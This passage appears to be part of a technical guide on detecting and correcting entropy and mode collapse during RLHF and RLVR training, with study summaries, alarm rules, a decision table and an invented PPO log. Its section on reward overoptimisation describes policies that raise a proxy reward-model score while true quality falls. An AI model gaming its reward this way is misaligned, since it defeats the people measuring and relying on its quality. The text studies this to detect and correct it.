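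Reward-model scores rarely tie, so learning in RLHF does not stop in quite this way. Instead, GRPO magnifies the small score differences that remain. PPO with a value model doesn't compare answers within a group, but if the answers to a prompt are all alike and the value model has learned their usual score, the remaining advantages mostly reflect the value model's prediction errors.

### Starting from an overtrained checkpoint

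Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a policy so much that reinforcement learning goes badly from the start. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved checkpoints after different amounts of training. They trained five of these checkpoints with GRPO for 400 steps, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. Answers earned a reward only if they passed every test. The table shows averages over three random seeds.

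| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Teams often choose the supervised checkpoint with the highest accuracy, and here that rule selected the worst starting point.

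Aphale and Liu explain the result as a cycle with five stages. Long fine-tuning lowers entropy, so the answers in each group become nearly identical. Their rewards then stop differing, which removes the gradient. The policy stagnates, and leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay degrade it further. In one seed's run from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, pass@1 fell to 2.0% by step 200. At that pass rate, 85% of groups would have identical rewards, nearly all of them because every answer was wrong.

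Several of the study's numbers do not fit this explanation. At step 200, pass@10 was 17.6%, close to the 18.3% expected from ten independent attempts with a 2% chance of success each. If the answers had been nearly identical, ten attempts would have succeeded barely more often than one. A missing gradient also leaves a policy roughly unchanged, so it cannot easily explain why pass@1 had already fallen from 18.7% to 8.5% by step 50, when about half the groups should still have had differing rewards.

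Aphale and Liu also tried to repair the 5.8-epoch checkpoint by retraining it with label smoothing, which spreads some probability over the whole vocabulary. Its pass@1 rose to 60%. At that level, fewer than 2% of groups should have tied rewards, but its best pass@10 during GRPO was only 21.4%, the lowest in the study, so something other than tied rewards must have damaged that run. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta=0.01$ did not help either, though they tried only this value and ran both repairs with a single seed.

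The size of the effect is uncertain too. In an evaluation with 128 samples per problem, the 1.0-epoch and 5.8-epoch checkpoints finished with pass@10 of 59.7% and 55.3%, a much smaller gap than in the table. All five Qwen checkpoints scored lower after GRPO than before, so the GRPO recipe may have been a poor fit for this model. Four checkpoints of a stronger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, improved slightly, and longer fine-tuning did not clearly harm them.

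The entropy values describe only the first token of an answer, because the probe reads the prompt without generating any text. The estimates of tied groups also apply the formula to an average success rate, but it holds only for individual prompts. For the DeepSeek checkpoint with a pass@1 of 35.1%, the formula estimates that 3.2% of groups are tied. But the checkpoint's pass@10 was 83.8%, so all ten attempts failed about 16% of the time, and groups of eight must have failed at least that often on the same problems. Teams should count ties directly instead of calculating them from the average.

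The study suggests that accuracy alone is a poor guide to which supervised checkpoint will train well. Measuring entropy and diversity before reinforcement learning takes little compute, and short trial runs from two or three checkpoints test the choice of checkpoint more directly.

### Repeated sampling loses its value

A policy can become more accurate on average while solving fewer problems. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128 is 99.9%. After training, it solves 60 of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Pass@1 rises to 54%, and pass@128 falls to 60%.

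Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in RLVR models for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ones. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) also found that the base model matched or passed the GRPO-trained model as attempts increased towards 256.

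The base model's extra successes may be lucky guesses, since a mathematics checker usually looks only at the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a success only if an automatic verifier also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the model from *DAPO* beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

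Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are too small to establish whether the models reasoned correctly or guessed on difficult mathematics. The programming results are harder to attribute to guessing, because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

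A lower pass@k also does not prove that the model learned nothing new during training. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. The model came to solve some of them during training, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a problem with a 0.2% success rate goes unsolved in 256 attempts 60% of the time. But when they trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO's usual advantages are zero when every answer in a group fails, so this training requires an update that still penalises wrong answers.

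*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how sharpening existing skills could produce new abilities. Long solutions require many correct steps, so improvements at each step multiply. If a solution has ten steps, raising the success rate of each from 60% to 90% raises the overall success rate from 0.6% to 35%. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the ProRL team argues that earlier experiments covered too few domains and stopped too soon. The survey concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens choices on tasks the base model can already do, but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

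For someone monitoring a run, the timing of the loss matters more than the dispute about new abilities. Between epochs 5 and 20 of Chen and colleagues' run, average pass@1 (single-answer accuracy) on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have given up 0.4 points of pass@1 and avoided the 4.6-point drop in pass@256.

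They attribute the loss to overtraining on problems the policy can already solve. If one of eight answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which gives a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Further updates on the problem cannot raise it, but they still concentrate probability on the most common solutions. The argument is weaker when successes are rare. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% produces a correct answer in about 4% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 72%, so reinforcing that answer would still help.

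Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, locates the damage in problems that the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight sampled answers contains no correct one 92% of the time. GRPO then gets no training signal from the problem, while updates on easier problems change the shared weights and can make the rare solution too unlikely to be sampled. The ideal KL-regularised policy would make that solution more likely, so the damage comes from limited sampling.

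Zhou therefore calls entropy collapse a symptom that does not by itself explain the loss. To test this, Zhou kept the policy close to the base model on problems where eight base-model answers had all failed, and used ordinary GRPO on the rest. Across three seeds, this improved both pass@1 and success over many attempts compared with GRPO alone. Lower entropy on problems the model already solves did no comparable harm. Grouping the probe set's problems by the base model's success rate would show where a run is losing solutions, which a single average of entropy or pass@k cannot show.

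All of these results come from automatically checked rewards. In RLHF, the nearest equivalent is sampling several answers and keeping the one a reward model or a person prefers. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 answers scores about 1.8 points above the average. If the standard deviation falls to 0.3, the gain is about 0.5 points. The reward spread within each prompt therefore indicates how much a user or a later training stage can still gain from extra samples.

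### Rising scores and falling quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on reward overoptimisation. A large "gold" reward model replaced human raters, and smaller reward models were trained on its judgements. As policies were optimised against the smaller models, those models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This shows that quality can fall while the optimised score rises. The experiment measured how far each policy had moved by its KL divergence, which can stay small during a collapse, so the results don't show whether lost variety contributes to the fall in quality.

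The runs described earlier, by Çağatan and Akgün and by Kirk and colleagues, show that collapse and overoptimisation can each occur without the other. An entropy bonus therefore does not protect against a faulty reward model.

RLHF can also improve quality without narrowing a model's answers as much. In the RLHF experiments in *Escaping Policy Contraction*, the modified PPO kept more of the supervised model's answers than ordinary PPO did, and its win rates were 2 to 4 points higher. The gains persisted under different decoding settings. The method adjusts reward, entropy and KL together, so the higher win rates may not come from diversity itself.

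Collapse and a widespread flaw in the policy's answers often have the same cause. Suppose a policy gives eight kinds of answer equally often, and the reward model overrates one kind that has a flaw. At first, one answer in eight has the flaw. PPO then makes that kind more likely, until nearly every answer has the flaw and the policy has collapsed.

Collapse makes errors in the reward model harder to undo. Even after the team corrects them, PPO can reinforce better kinds of answer only if the policy still samples them. The preference data for the next round is also worse, because annotators rarely see the alternatives.

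Diversity metrics can miss overoptimisation when the policy's outputs remain varied. The most direct check is to have people compare the policy's answers with the supervised model's at regular intervals, and to plot the policy's win rate beside its reward-model score. If the score keeps rising after the win rate has started to fall, the policy is overoptimising, regardless of its entropy.

### Why scoring answers one at a time misses collapse

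Most evaluations score each answer separately and average the scores. The average stays the same when probability moves between two equally good answers. If eight story plots would each earn 8 out of 10, a policy that always uses one of them scores the same as one that uses all eight. Win rates have the same weakness, because a judge usually compares one answer from each model. Detecting per-input collapse requires at least two answers to the same prompt.

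*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes this as one case of a broader problem, in which a system fails while every measurement in use stays normal. The paper distinguishes failures that no available measurement could reveal from those that a team could detect but doesn't measure. Collapse is the second kind, because sampling each prompt several times is enough to expose it.

Bajaj cites "empirical data" in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell 6.5-fold. The figures come from a simulation in Pandey (2026), *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, that involved no language model and no RLHF. Pandey generated five weekly sets of 100 outputs, drawing them from 20 categories in the first two weeks, 8 in the next two and 3 in the last. The simulation held accuracy nearly constant by design, so it does not show that accuracy stays flat when diversity falls. Diversity,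 measured as the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, fell from 0.200 to 0.030, which is closer to 6.7-fold.

The simulation illustrates how an entropy score that adjusts to the surviving categories can look healthy during a collapse. Pandey also reports entropy divided by its maximum for the number of categories still in use. This score was 0.965 in week 1, with 20 categories, and 0.973 in week 4, with only 8 left. Converting the same values into an effective number of categories gives 18 in week 1, 7.6 in week 4 and 2.6 in week 5.

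Pandey also describes a real recommendation system that began to show users repetitive content while its accuracy metrics stayed good. Engineers confirmed the problem only one to two weeks later, after an audit of output diversity. Pandey gives no production data, and a recommendation system is not an RLHF policy. Chen and colleagues' run is better evidence for language models, because single-answer accuracy held steady while success over many attempts fell.

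### What users notice

Users notice collapse most easily when they ask for the same kind of creative work more than once. In an early comparison, *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) had Llama-2-7B and its chat version each invent 100 customers and write their reviews of a coffee machine. The chat model's customers were more alike, and its reviews were more repetitive.

In a second test, each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's continuations formed a few tight clusters. When Mohammadi changed the text to move it away from the chat model's usual wording, the model returned to that wording. The chat template cannot explain these results, because the prompt was plain text. The comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the chat model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Some of the base model's extra variety may also have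 been factual errors about Hopper.

Narrowing can also affect opinions and advice. In the cultural-value experiments, Dierking and colleagues trained models only on multiple-choice questions and excluded all questions about work and family. The models still came to favour the trained side on those topics, including in free-form answers. Someone asking for career advice could therefore receive a view that training had reinforced on unrelated subjects. The paired neutral and steered prompts described earlier would reveal this.

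Even when collapse is noticed late, the lost ability can sometimes be recovered. Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 models that could almost never adopt the opposing view and briefly trained them to recognise which answer expressed which view. The models could then take the requested side on more than 90% of held-out questions, while mostly keeping their trained default. The recognition prompts resembled the test prompts, which may have made the recovery look more complete than it was.

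Users of a model with narrow outputs may not get more variety by switching to another model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that individual models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and that different models give very similar answers. RLHF is only one possible cause, because developers also share pretraining sources and fine-tune models on one another's output. A team can measure this overlap by running its open-ended probe prompts on a few other developers' models and comparing the distance between different models' answers with the distance between answers from the same model.

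## Deciding whether falling entropy is a fault

Policy entropy usually falls when training is working, because a policy that learns to avoid bad answers spreads its probability over fewer continuations. The fall becomes a fault when the policy loses answers that are still useful, or when entropy keeps falling without any improvement. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) makes low entropy the training goal. The model receives no correct answers during training, and its only reward is the negative of its average token entropy.

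### A law that links entropy to accuracy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the relation between entropy $H$ and accuracy on validation problems $R$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and its training data. As entropy falls, $e^H$ shrinks and accuracy rises. At zero entropy, $e^H$ equals 1 and accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b-a$.

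The evidence comes from 11 base models in four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained without a KL penalty on mathematics and programming problems with automatically checked answers. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. For Qwen2.5-7B, three different algorithms produced the same curve.

A team could use the law early in a run to estimate how much accuracy further training will add. Suppose accuracy is 30% when entropy is 0.60 nats and 40% when entropy has fallen to 0.30. These two points give $a=21.2$ and $b=68.6$, so the ceiling is about 47%. Continuing unchanged is therefore unlikely to reach 55%, but if the team needs only 45%, the falling entropy is not in itself a reason to stop.

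Two measurements are too few in practice, because an error of one point in the second accuracy score moves the estimated ceiling in this example by 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues evaluated every four sampling steps and fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models. Over the next 200 steps, the curve's predictions were typically off by 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The formula forecasts accuracy at a given entropy, but not how soon the run will reach that entropy.

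A close fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could link them even if each only reflected training progress. The researchers also caution that the law may not be universal, because other teams saw different entropy patterns with other models or with answers from an outside source.

The law normally doesn't apply to RLHF, which uses a KL penalty and a learned reward. The ceiling is also a limit on average accuracy, so a run can approach it while losing variety or pass@k.

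### Near-zero entropy with good accuracy

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5. The methods were GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO and GTPO. Clip-Cov blocks changes to high-covariance tokens, while KL-Cov penalises those changes. EP-GRPO is an earlier method from two of the same researchers, and GTPO restrains entropy growth. Each run covered the same 8,000 problems once, with eight answers per problem and a reward for a correct final answer.

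The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, when the model always picks its most likely token, followed by pass@64.

| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 48.6% | 92.8% | 36.0% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 77.2% | 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 72.8% (before failure) | – |
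| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 68.6% | 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 73.2% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its final accuracy was far above the base model's at both model sizes. Anyone monitoring only entropy would have stopped a run that was still useful for single answers. The harm appeared in repeated sampling, where GTPO had the lowest pass@64 at both sizes.

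GTPO had near-zero entropy but the lowest accuracy of the trained 3B models and the second lowest of the 7B ones. If one curve covered all six methods, GTPO's accuracy should have been close to the ceiling, so a curve fitted to one method can't be used to rank others. This result doesn't refute the law within its original scope, since several of these methods deliberately change how entropy behaves.

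The accuracy ranking is uncertain because the six 3B scores span only 4.4 points, while a score near 65% on 500 problems has a 95% interval of about ±4 points. Each method also had only one training run. GTPO's 7-point drop in pass@64 at 3B is harder to attribute to the choice of test problems, but it also comes from a single run.

Yu and colleagues also grouped correct solutions by mathematical strategy and computed the effective number of strategies. Models trained with GTPO kept about 84% of the base model's effective number at 3B and 86% at 7B, the lowest shares in the study. Methods that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, but this comparison covers only six methods at one model size and five at the other.

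### A crash that other statistics reveal

The missing pass@64 value in the table is for the 7B Clip-Cov run, which failed between steps 3,600 and 4,000, when its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. The results table gives 72.8% at step 3,600, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the run clearly failed whichever starting value is correct.

Answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every answer was then wrong, so in most updates the model had no differences in reward to learn from. Clip-Cov's mechanism was also inactive in most of these updates and helped little.

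The truncation rate, the share of correctly formatted answers and the share of groups with no correct answer all track this failure directly, whereas entropy does not measure whether an answer finishes. A team can log these three metrics at every step, while the accuracy tests were 400 steps apart.

### When better answers alone lower entropy

Average entropy can fall even if the policy has not become more certain about any kind of answer. Yu and colleagues separate it by outcome:

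$$H=p\,H_{\text{correct}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and the other two terms are the average token entropies of correct and wrong ones. Wrong answers had higher entropy in all 12 of the study's trained models. The difference held when the researchers compared correct and wrong answers to the same questions, although for the two GTPO models it could have been due to chance.

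Suppose correct answers average 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.5. If the success rate rises from 30% to 80%, average entropy falls 37%, from 0.41 to 0.26 nats, although neither group's average has changed. Logging the two groups separately reveals this effect. A fall among correct answers deserves more attention, but it may still only mean that the policy has converged on one wording of the same solution.

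With a learned reward model, a team could instead split answers at a fixed score. The study did not test this, and the team would have to choose a new threshold whenever the reward model changed.

In the same study, the covariance formula predicted the direction of entropy change between saved checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, a better result than in the step-by-step tests described earlier. But this calculation uses the change in logits between two checkpoints, so it can explain a fall in entropy only after it has happened.

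### Entropy explosion

Entropy can also rise so far that the policy becomes too random and noise overwhelms the training signal. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this entropy explosion in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*.

Their example is Qwen3-8B-Base trained with DAPO, which raises the upper clipping limit to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, and accuracy rose during much of that period. Cui and colleagues' curve would predict a fall in accuracy, but it does not cover runs that use measures to prevent collapse. After step 100, entropy stayed high and unstable while accuracy levelled off.

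The extra uncertainty did not appear to support a wider search for solutions. Early in training, the high-entropy positions often held words such as "wait" and "perhaps". By steps 80 to 200, they mostly held stock words such as "so" and "let". Wu and colleagues also separated entropy by the sign of the advantage and found that answers with negative advantages accounted for most of the growth in entropy.

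The alternative advantage calculation kept entropy lower. Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 39.7% to 48.2%, while pass@16 barely changed, at 71.2% and 71.6%. The original run's higher entropy therefore did not help it solve more problems. However, the gain on AIME 2025 was only 2.2 points, and each competition has just 30 problems.

An alarm should therefore cover both rising and falling entropy. A rise is suspect if held-out quality has stopped improving, and more so if a growing share of answers fails the quality check. A rise needs no correction if pass@k improves with it.

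### Three alarm rules

**A fixed floor** is the simplest rule. *Entropy collapse*, a documentation page for the monitoring tool rlwatch, describes a detector with a default threshold of 1.0. The detector ignores the first 20 steps, then issues a warning after 25 consecutive steps below the threshold and a critical alert after 50. Both alerts can repeat if entropy recovers and then falls again.

This default would raise false alarms in many of the runs discussed here. Jin and colleagues' models started at about 0.37 nats, so the critical alert would sound around step 70 even in the run where a higher clipping limit raised entropy to 0.54. Verma trained a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as its answers converged and learning stalled. The alert would correctly flag that run, but only because it would have sounded regardless of how training went.

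The documentation recommends a lower threshold for models that normally run at low entropy. It also notes that requiring fewer consecutive steps gives faster alerts but more false ones. No single threshold can suit every project, since typical entropy across Verma's families of runs ranged from 0.4–0.5 in one family to 2.6–3.8 in another.

**Measuring the fall relative to the run's own baseline** avoids the problem of scale. For example, an alert might trigger when average entropy over ten steps drops below half its starting value. rlwatch records an early baseline and includes it in each alert, but triggers alerts only on the fixed threshold.

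The relative rule triggers early, but it can't distinguish learning from collapse. Entropy approached zero for every model in Cui and colleagues' runs, so the rule would have triggered in all of them, probably while accuracy was still rising fast. When it triggers, that is a good reason to run the probe set but not to stop training.

**A fall together with a reward plateau** is the rule used by Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions through up to 75 rounds of web searches and other tool calls. A second model scored each final answer against a reference. Their alarm compares moving averages of entropy and score over a window of $w$ updates:

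$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u\ge\delta_H\quad\text{and}\quad|\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\le\delta_a.$$

Here $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ are the averages at update $u$, and $\delta_H$ and $\delta_a$ are tolerances. Both conditions must hold for $P$ consecutive checks. The score $a$ leaves out the bonuses and penalties that the training reward adds for behaviour such as repeated searches, because these could hide a plateau in answer quality.

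Under Cui and colleagues' law, entropy cannot keep falling while accuracy stays flat. In the earlier example, a fall from 0.15 to 0.10 nats should add 1.2 points of accuracy. Tai and colleagues' alarm therefore detects a departure from the law, in which the policy keeps losing entropy without gaining accuracy.

The rule can miss problems in two cases. It requires the score to change little in either direction, so it could miss a sharp drop. It also requires entropy to still be falling, so it doesn't trigger if scores level off only after entropy has stopped falling.

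A modified rule avoids both problems. It triggers when entropy is below a set share of its baseline and held-out quality has risen by less than a set amount over the window. Falling quality therefore meets the second condition, and low entropy meets the first even if it has stopped falling. The rule still can't detect narrowing while quality improves, so the diversity scores need their own check.

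Noise limits how quickly any rule can detect a plateau. Tai and colleagues used 32 prompts per step. If average scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two five-step averages has a standard error of about 0.045. An improvement of 0.04, or 4 points on a 100-point scale, could easily look like a plateau. Longer windows reduce this risk but take more time. Generating answers took about 25 minutes per step in the later part of the run, so five more steps would add about two hours, plus the time for the updates.

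| Rule | False alarms | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | Very common if the floor comes from another project | Set by the required number of steps | Large falls that stay above the floor |
| Fall from baseline | Common during ordinary learning | Short | Whether the fall brought any benefit |
| Fall with a plateau | Fewer, but noise can imitate a plateau | Longest | Crashes, plateaus that start late, and lost variety while scores rise |

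When their alarm was triggered, Tai and colleagues restored the model and optimiser from step 20, before the collapse. They raised the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowered the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run scored higher on validation than the original continuation.

The result supports the diagnosis, but it comes from one run in which several things changed at once. The resumed run scored 42.3% on its last validation, with a limit of 75 rounds of tool use. The reported benchmark score with a limit of 50 rounds was 35.7%, so the higher limit may explain some of the apparent recovery.

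An agent's behaviour may give an earlier warning than its reward. In failed experiments with a search agent, Verma saw the number of turns per task become erratic about 15 steps before reward fell. As a rule of thumb from those runs, Verma suggests investigating when the number of turns exceeds 1.5 times its baseline.

The right trade-off between false alarms and delay depends on what the alarm triggers. If an unnecessary rollback discards 50 good steps and ignoring a real collapse wastes 100, rolling back is worthwhile only when the probability of collapse is above one third. An extra run of the probe set takes much less compute, so a weaker signal is enough to justify it. A relative fall in entropy can trigger the probe run, and the rollback can be delayed until several statistics provide evidence of collapse.

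### A decision table

In the table below, reward is the score that training optimises, and reward spread is how much that score varies among responses to the same prompt. Diversity is measured only among acceptable answers to prompts where variety is useful. Held-out quality is measured with correctness tests or, in RLHF, by having people or an independent judge compare the model's responses with the supervised model's. A change counts only if it is larger than the measurement error.

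| Entropy | Reward | Reward spread | Answer diversity | Held-out quality | Diagnosis and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Rising | Steady or slowly falling | Steady | Rising | Ordinary learning; continue |
| Falling | Rising | Falling | Falling | Rising | Reliability at the cost of variety; continue only if users need one good answer |
| Falling or very low | Flat | Falling or near zero | Falling | Flat or falling | Collapse; pause and return to an earlier checkpoint |
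| Steady | Rising | Any | Falling | Flat or rising | Mode collapse that token entropy missed; inspect the answers |
| Any | Rising | Any | Any | Falling | Reward overoptimisation; correct the reward before resuming |
| Rising | Flat | Any | Steady, or falling as more answers fail the check | Flat or falling | Entropy explosion; reduce the pressure towards randomness |
| Any | Falling sharply | Near zero | Too few acceptable answers to measure | Falling sharply | Broken output; stop and check length, truncation and format |

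A flat score on a held-out test is informative only if the test has enough questions to detect a change. Verma gives 95% intervals of about ±16 points for 36 questions and ±4.4 for 500, at an accuracy near 50%. In one run, entropy drifted down from about 0.73 to 0.64, and Verma credited the tighter policy with gains of 8.4 and 5.6 points on two question sets. Those gains match three and two extra correct answers out of 36, so they are weak evidence that the drop in entropy was productive.

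A model's confidence can also become less reliable while its accuracy stays flat. Jin and colleagues found that more severe entropy collapse went with worse calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Teams that treat agreement among sampled answers as a sign of correctness should therefore measure calibration when they assess held-out quality.

### Reading one log

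The log below is from an invented PPO run with a learned reward model and a KL penalty. Every 50 steps, the team samples 16 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and computes the Vendi score of the acceptable ones. An independent judge compares the policy with the supervised model on 500 other prompts.

| Step | Entropy (nats) | Reward-model score | Reward spread | Vendi score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
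| 0 | 0.60 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 3.9 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 0.88 | 3.8 | 64% |
| 150 | 0.24 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 67% |
| 200 | 0.17 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 2.9 | 67% |
| 250 | 0.11 | 1.8 | 0.34 | 2.2 | 66% |
| 300 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 1.9 | 63% |

rlwatch's default alarm sounds at about step 70, because entropy was below 1.0 from the start. A rule that looks for a 50% fall sounds at step 100. Both are false alarms: the win rate has risen by 14 points, and the Vendi score has hardly changed.

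Up to step 150, each 0.1 nat drop in entropy came with a gain of roughly 4 to 6 points in win rate. Between steps 150 and 200, entropy fell by another 0.07 nats with no gain in win rate, and the Vendi score dropped by 0.7. If the 95% interval for the paired change in Vendi score is ±0.2, the loss of variety is real. The spread of rewards also fell by almost a third over the same steps.

The team first rules out simpler explanations. Average length has stayed between 210 and 225 tokens, fewer than 1% of answers reach the limit, and the share of acceptable answers is steady. Nobody has changed the sampling settings, the reward model or the software. Resampling from the checkpoints at steps 150 and 200 gives the same result.

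The run began to collapse between steps 150 and 200. The team should pause at step 200 and return to step 150, which discards 50 steps. Waiting until step 300 would discard 150 steps. Even at step 300, the win rate alone would not justify going back, because each value has an interval of about ±4 points and the later decline could be noise.

Tai and colleagues' rule could have missed this collapse. Suppose the team applies it to these rows with tolerances of 0.05 nats for entropy and 0.1 for the reward-model score. Both conditions hold at steps 200 and 250, but the entropy condition fails at step 300 because entropy has fallen by only 0.03 nats since the previous check. The alarm would sound at step 250 if it required two consecutive checks, but would never sound if it required three.

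## Correcting a run that is collapsing

Restoring an earlier checkpoint undoes a collapse, but resuming with the same settings will probably bring it back. The right change depends on what is narrowing. Some remedies raise the entropy of token choices, which does not guarantee more varied answers. Others reward variety in complete answers, or change the data or the starting checkpoint. Researchers have tested the token-level remedies almost entirely in RLVR, so the published settings are only starting points for RLHF.

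### Rewarding token entropy

The traditional remedy adds the policy's average token entropy $H$ to the objective, with a fixed weight $c$:

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\pi)+c\,H(\pi).$$

A single entropy-bonus weight rarely suits a whole run. Jin and colleagues note that a small weight has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise rapidly, though weights of 0.001 and 0.002 made their model less overconfident. But in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with a fixed bonus scored below ordinary GRPO on five of six mathematics benchmarks.

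An entropy bonus can also raise entropy without restoring any useful choices. Suppose the policy puts all its probability on one token at each position, then moves 1% of it evenly onto a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Entropy rises from zero to 0.18 nats, which looks like a recovery, but 87% of 200-token answers now contain at least one random token. Çağatan and Akgün's runs also showed that an entropy bonus does not prevent overoptimisation.

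An adaptive bonus applies only when entropy is below a target $\delta$, and its weight changes at every step $k$:

$$c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+\Delta & \text{if } H_k<\delta,\\ c_k-\Delta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Jin and colleagues set the target entropy to 0.366 nats, the starting policy's entropy on 1,000 training prompts. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO, and pass@64 was 73.8%, compared with 71.3%. With a target of 0.2 nats, average accuracy was 43.1%.

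These runs show that accuracy can rise in RLVR without a lasting fall in entropy. In RLHF, the entropy of the last healthy checkpoint is probably a safer target than the starting entropy, because by that checkpoint the policy has learned to avoid some bad answers.

Petrenko and colleagues avoid the memory cost of exact entropy with a method called REPO, which changes the advantage of each sampled token:

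$$\hat A'_t=\hat A_t-b\,(\log p_t+H_t).$$

In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, setting $b=0.1$ lowers the most likely token's advantage by 0.04 and raises the least likely token's by 0.15. A controller doubles the correction when entropy is below its initial value and halves it when entropy is above it. If the correction becomes small enough, its sign flips, so the controller can also lower entropy. A version of REPO that scales the correction by the size of the advantage outscored GRPO on both AppWorld and competition mathematics.

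### Changing which updates count

Clip-Higher, introduced with DAPO, keeps the lower limit on PPO's probability ratio at 0.8 and raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. This lets the probabilities of rare tokens with positive advantages increase faster. It is easy to try, but has no effect if the trainer makes only one update per batch.

Clip-Higher also has no entropy target, so entropy can keep rising. It did so when Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on AppWorld with DAPO's limits, and in the entropy explosion that Wu and colleagues described. Petrenko and colleagues' alternative, ADAPO, adjusts the upper limit between 1.20 and 1.32. It widens the limit's margin above 1 by 5% when entropy is below its initial value and narrows it by 5% when entropy is above. Starting from 1.28, the limit reaches its maximum after three low-entropy iterations, and ADAPO can then do no more to stop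 entropy from falling.

Tightening the lower clipping limit is another option. Park and colleagues report that adjusting the clipping limits alone prevented collapse in RLVR without reducing performance. But when Jin and colleagues tightened the lower limit in a run, entropy still collapsed and average accuracy fell to 42.2%.

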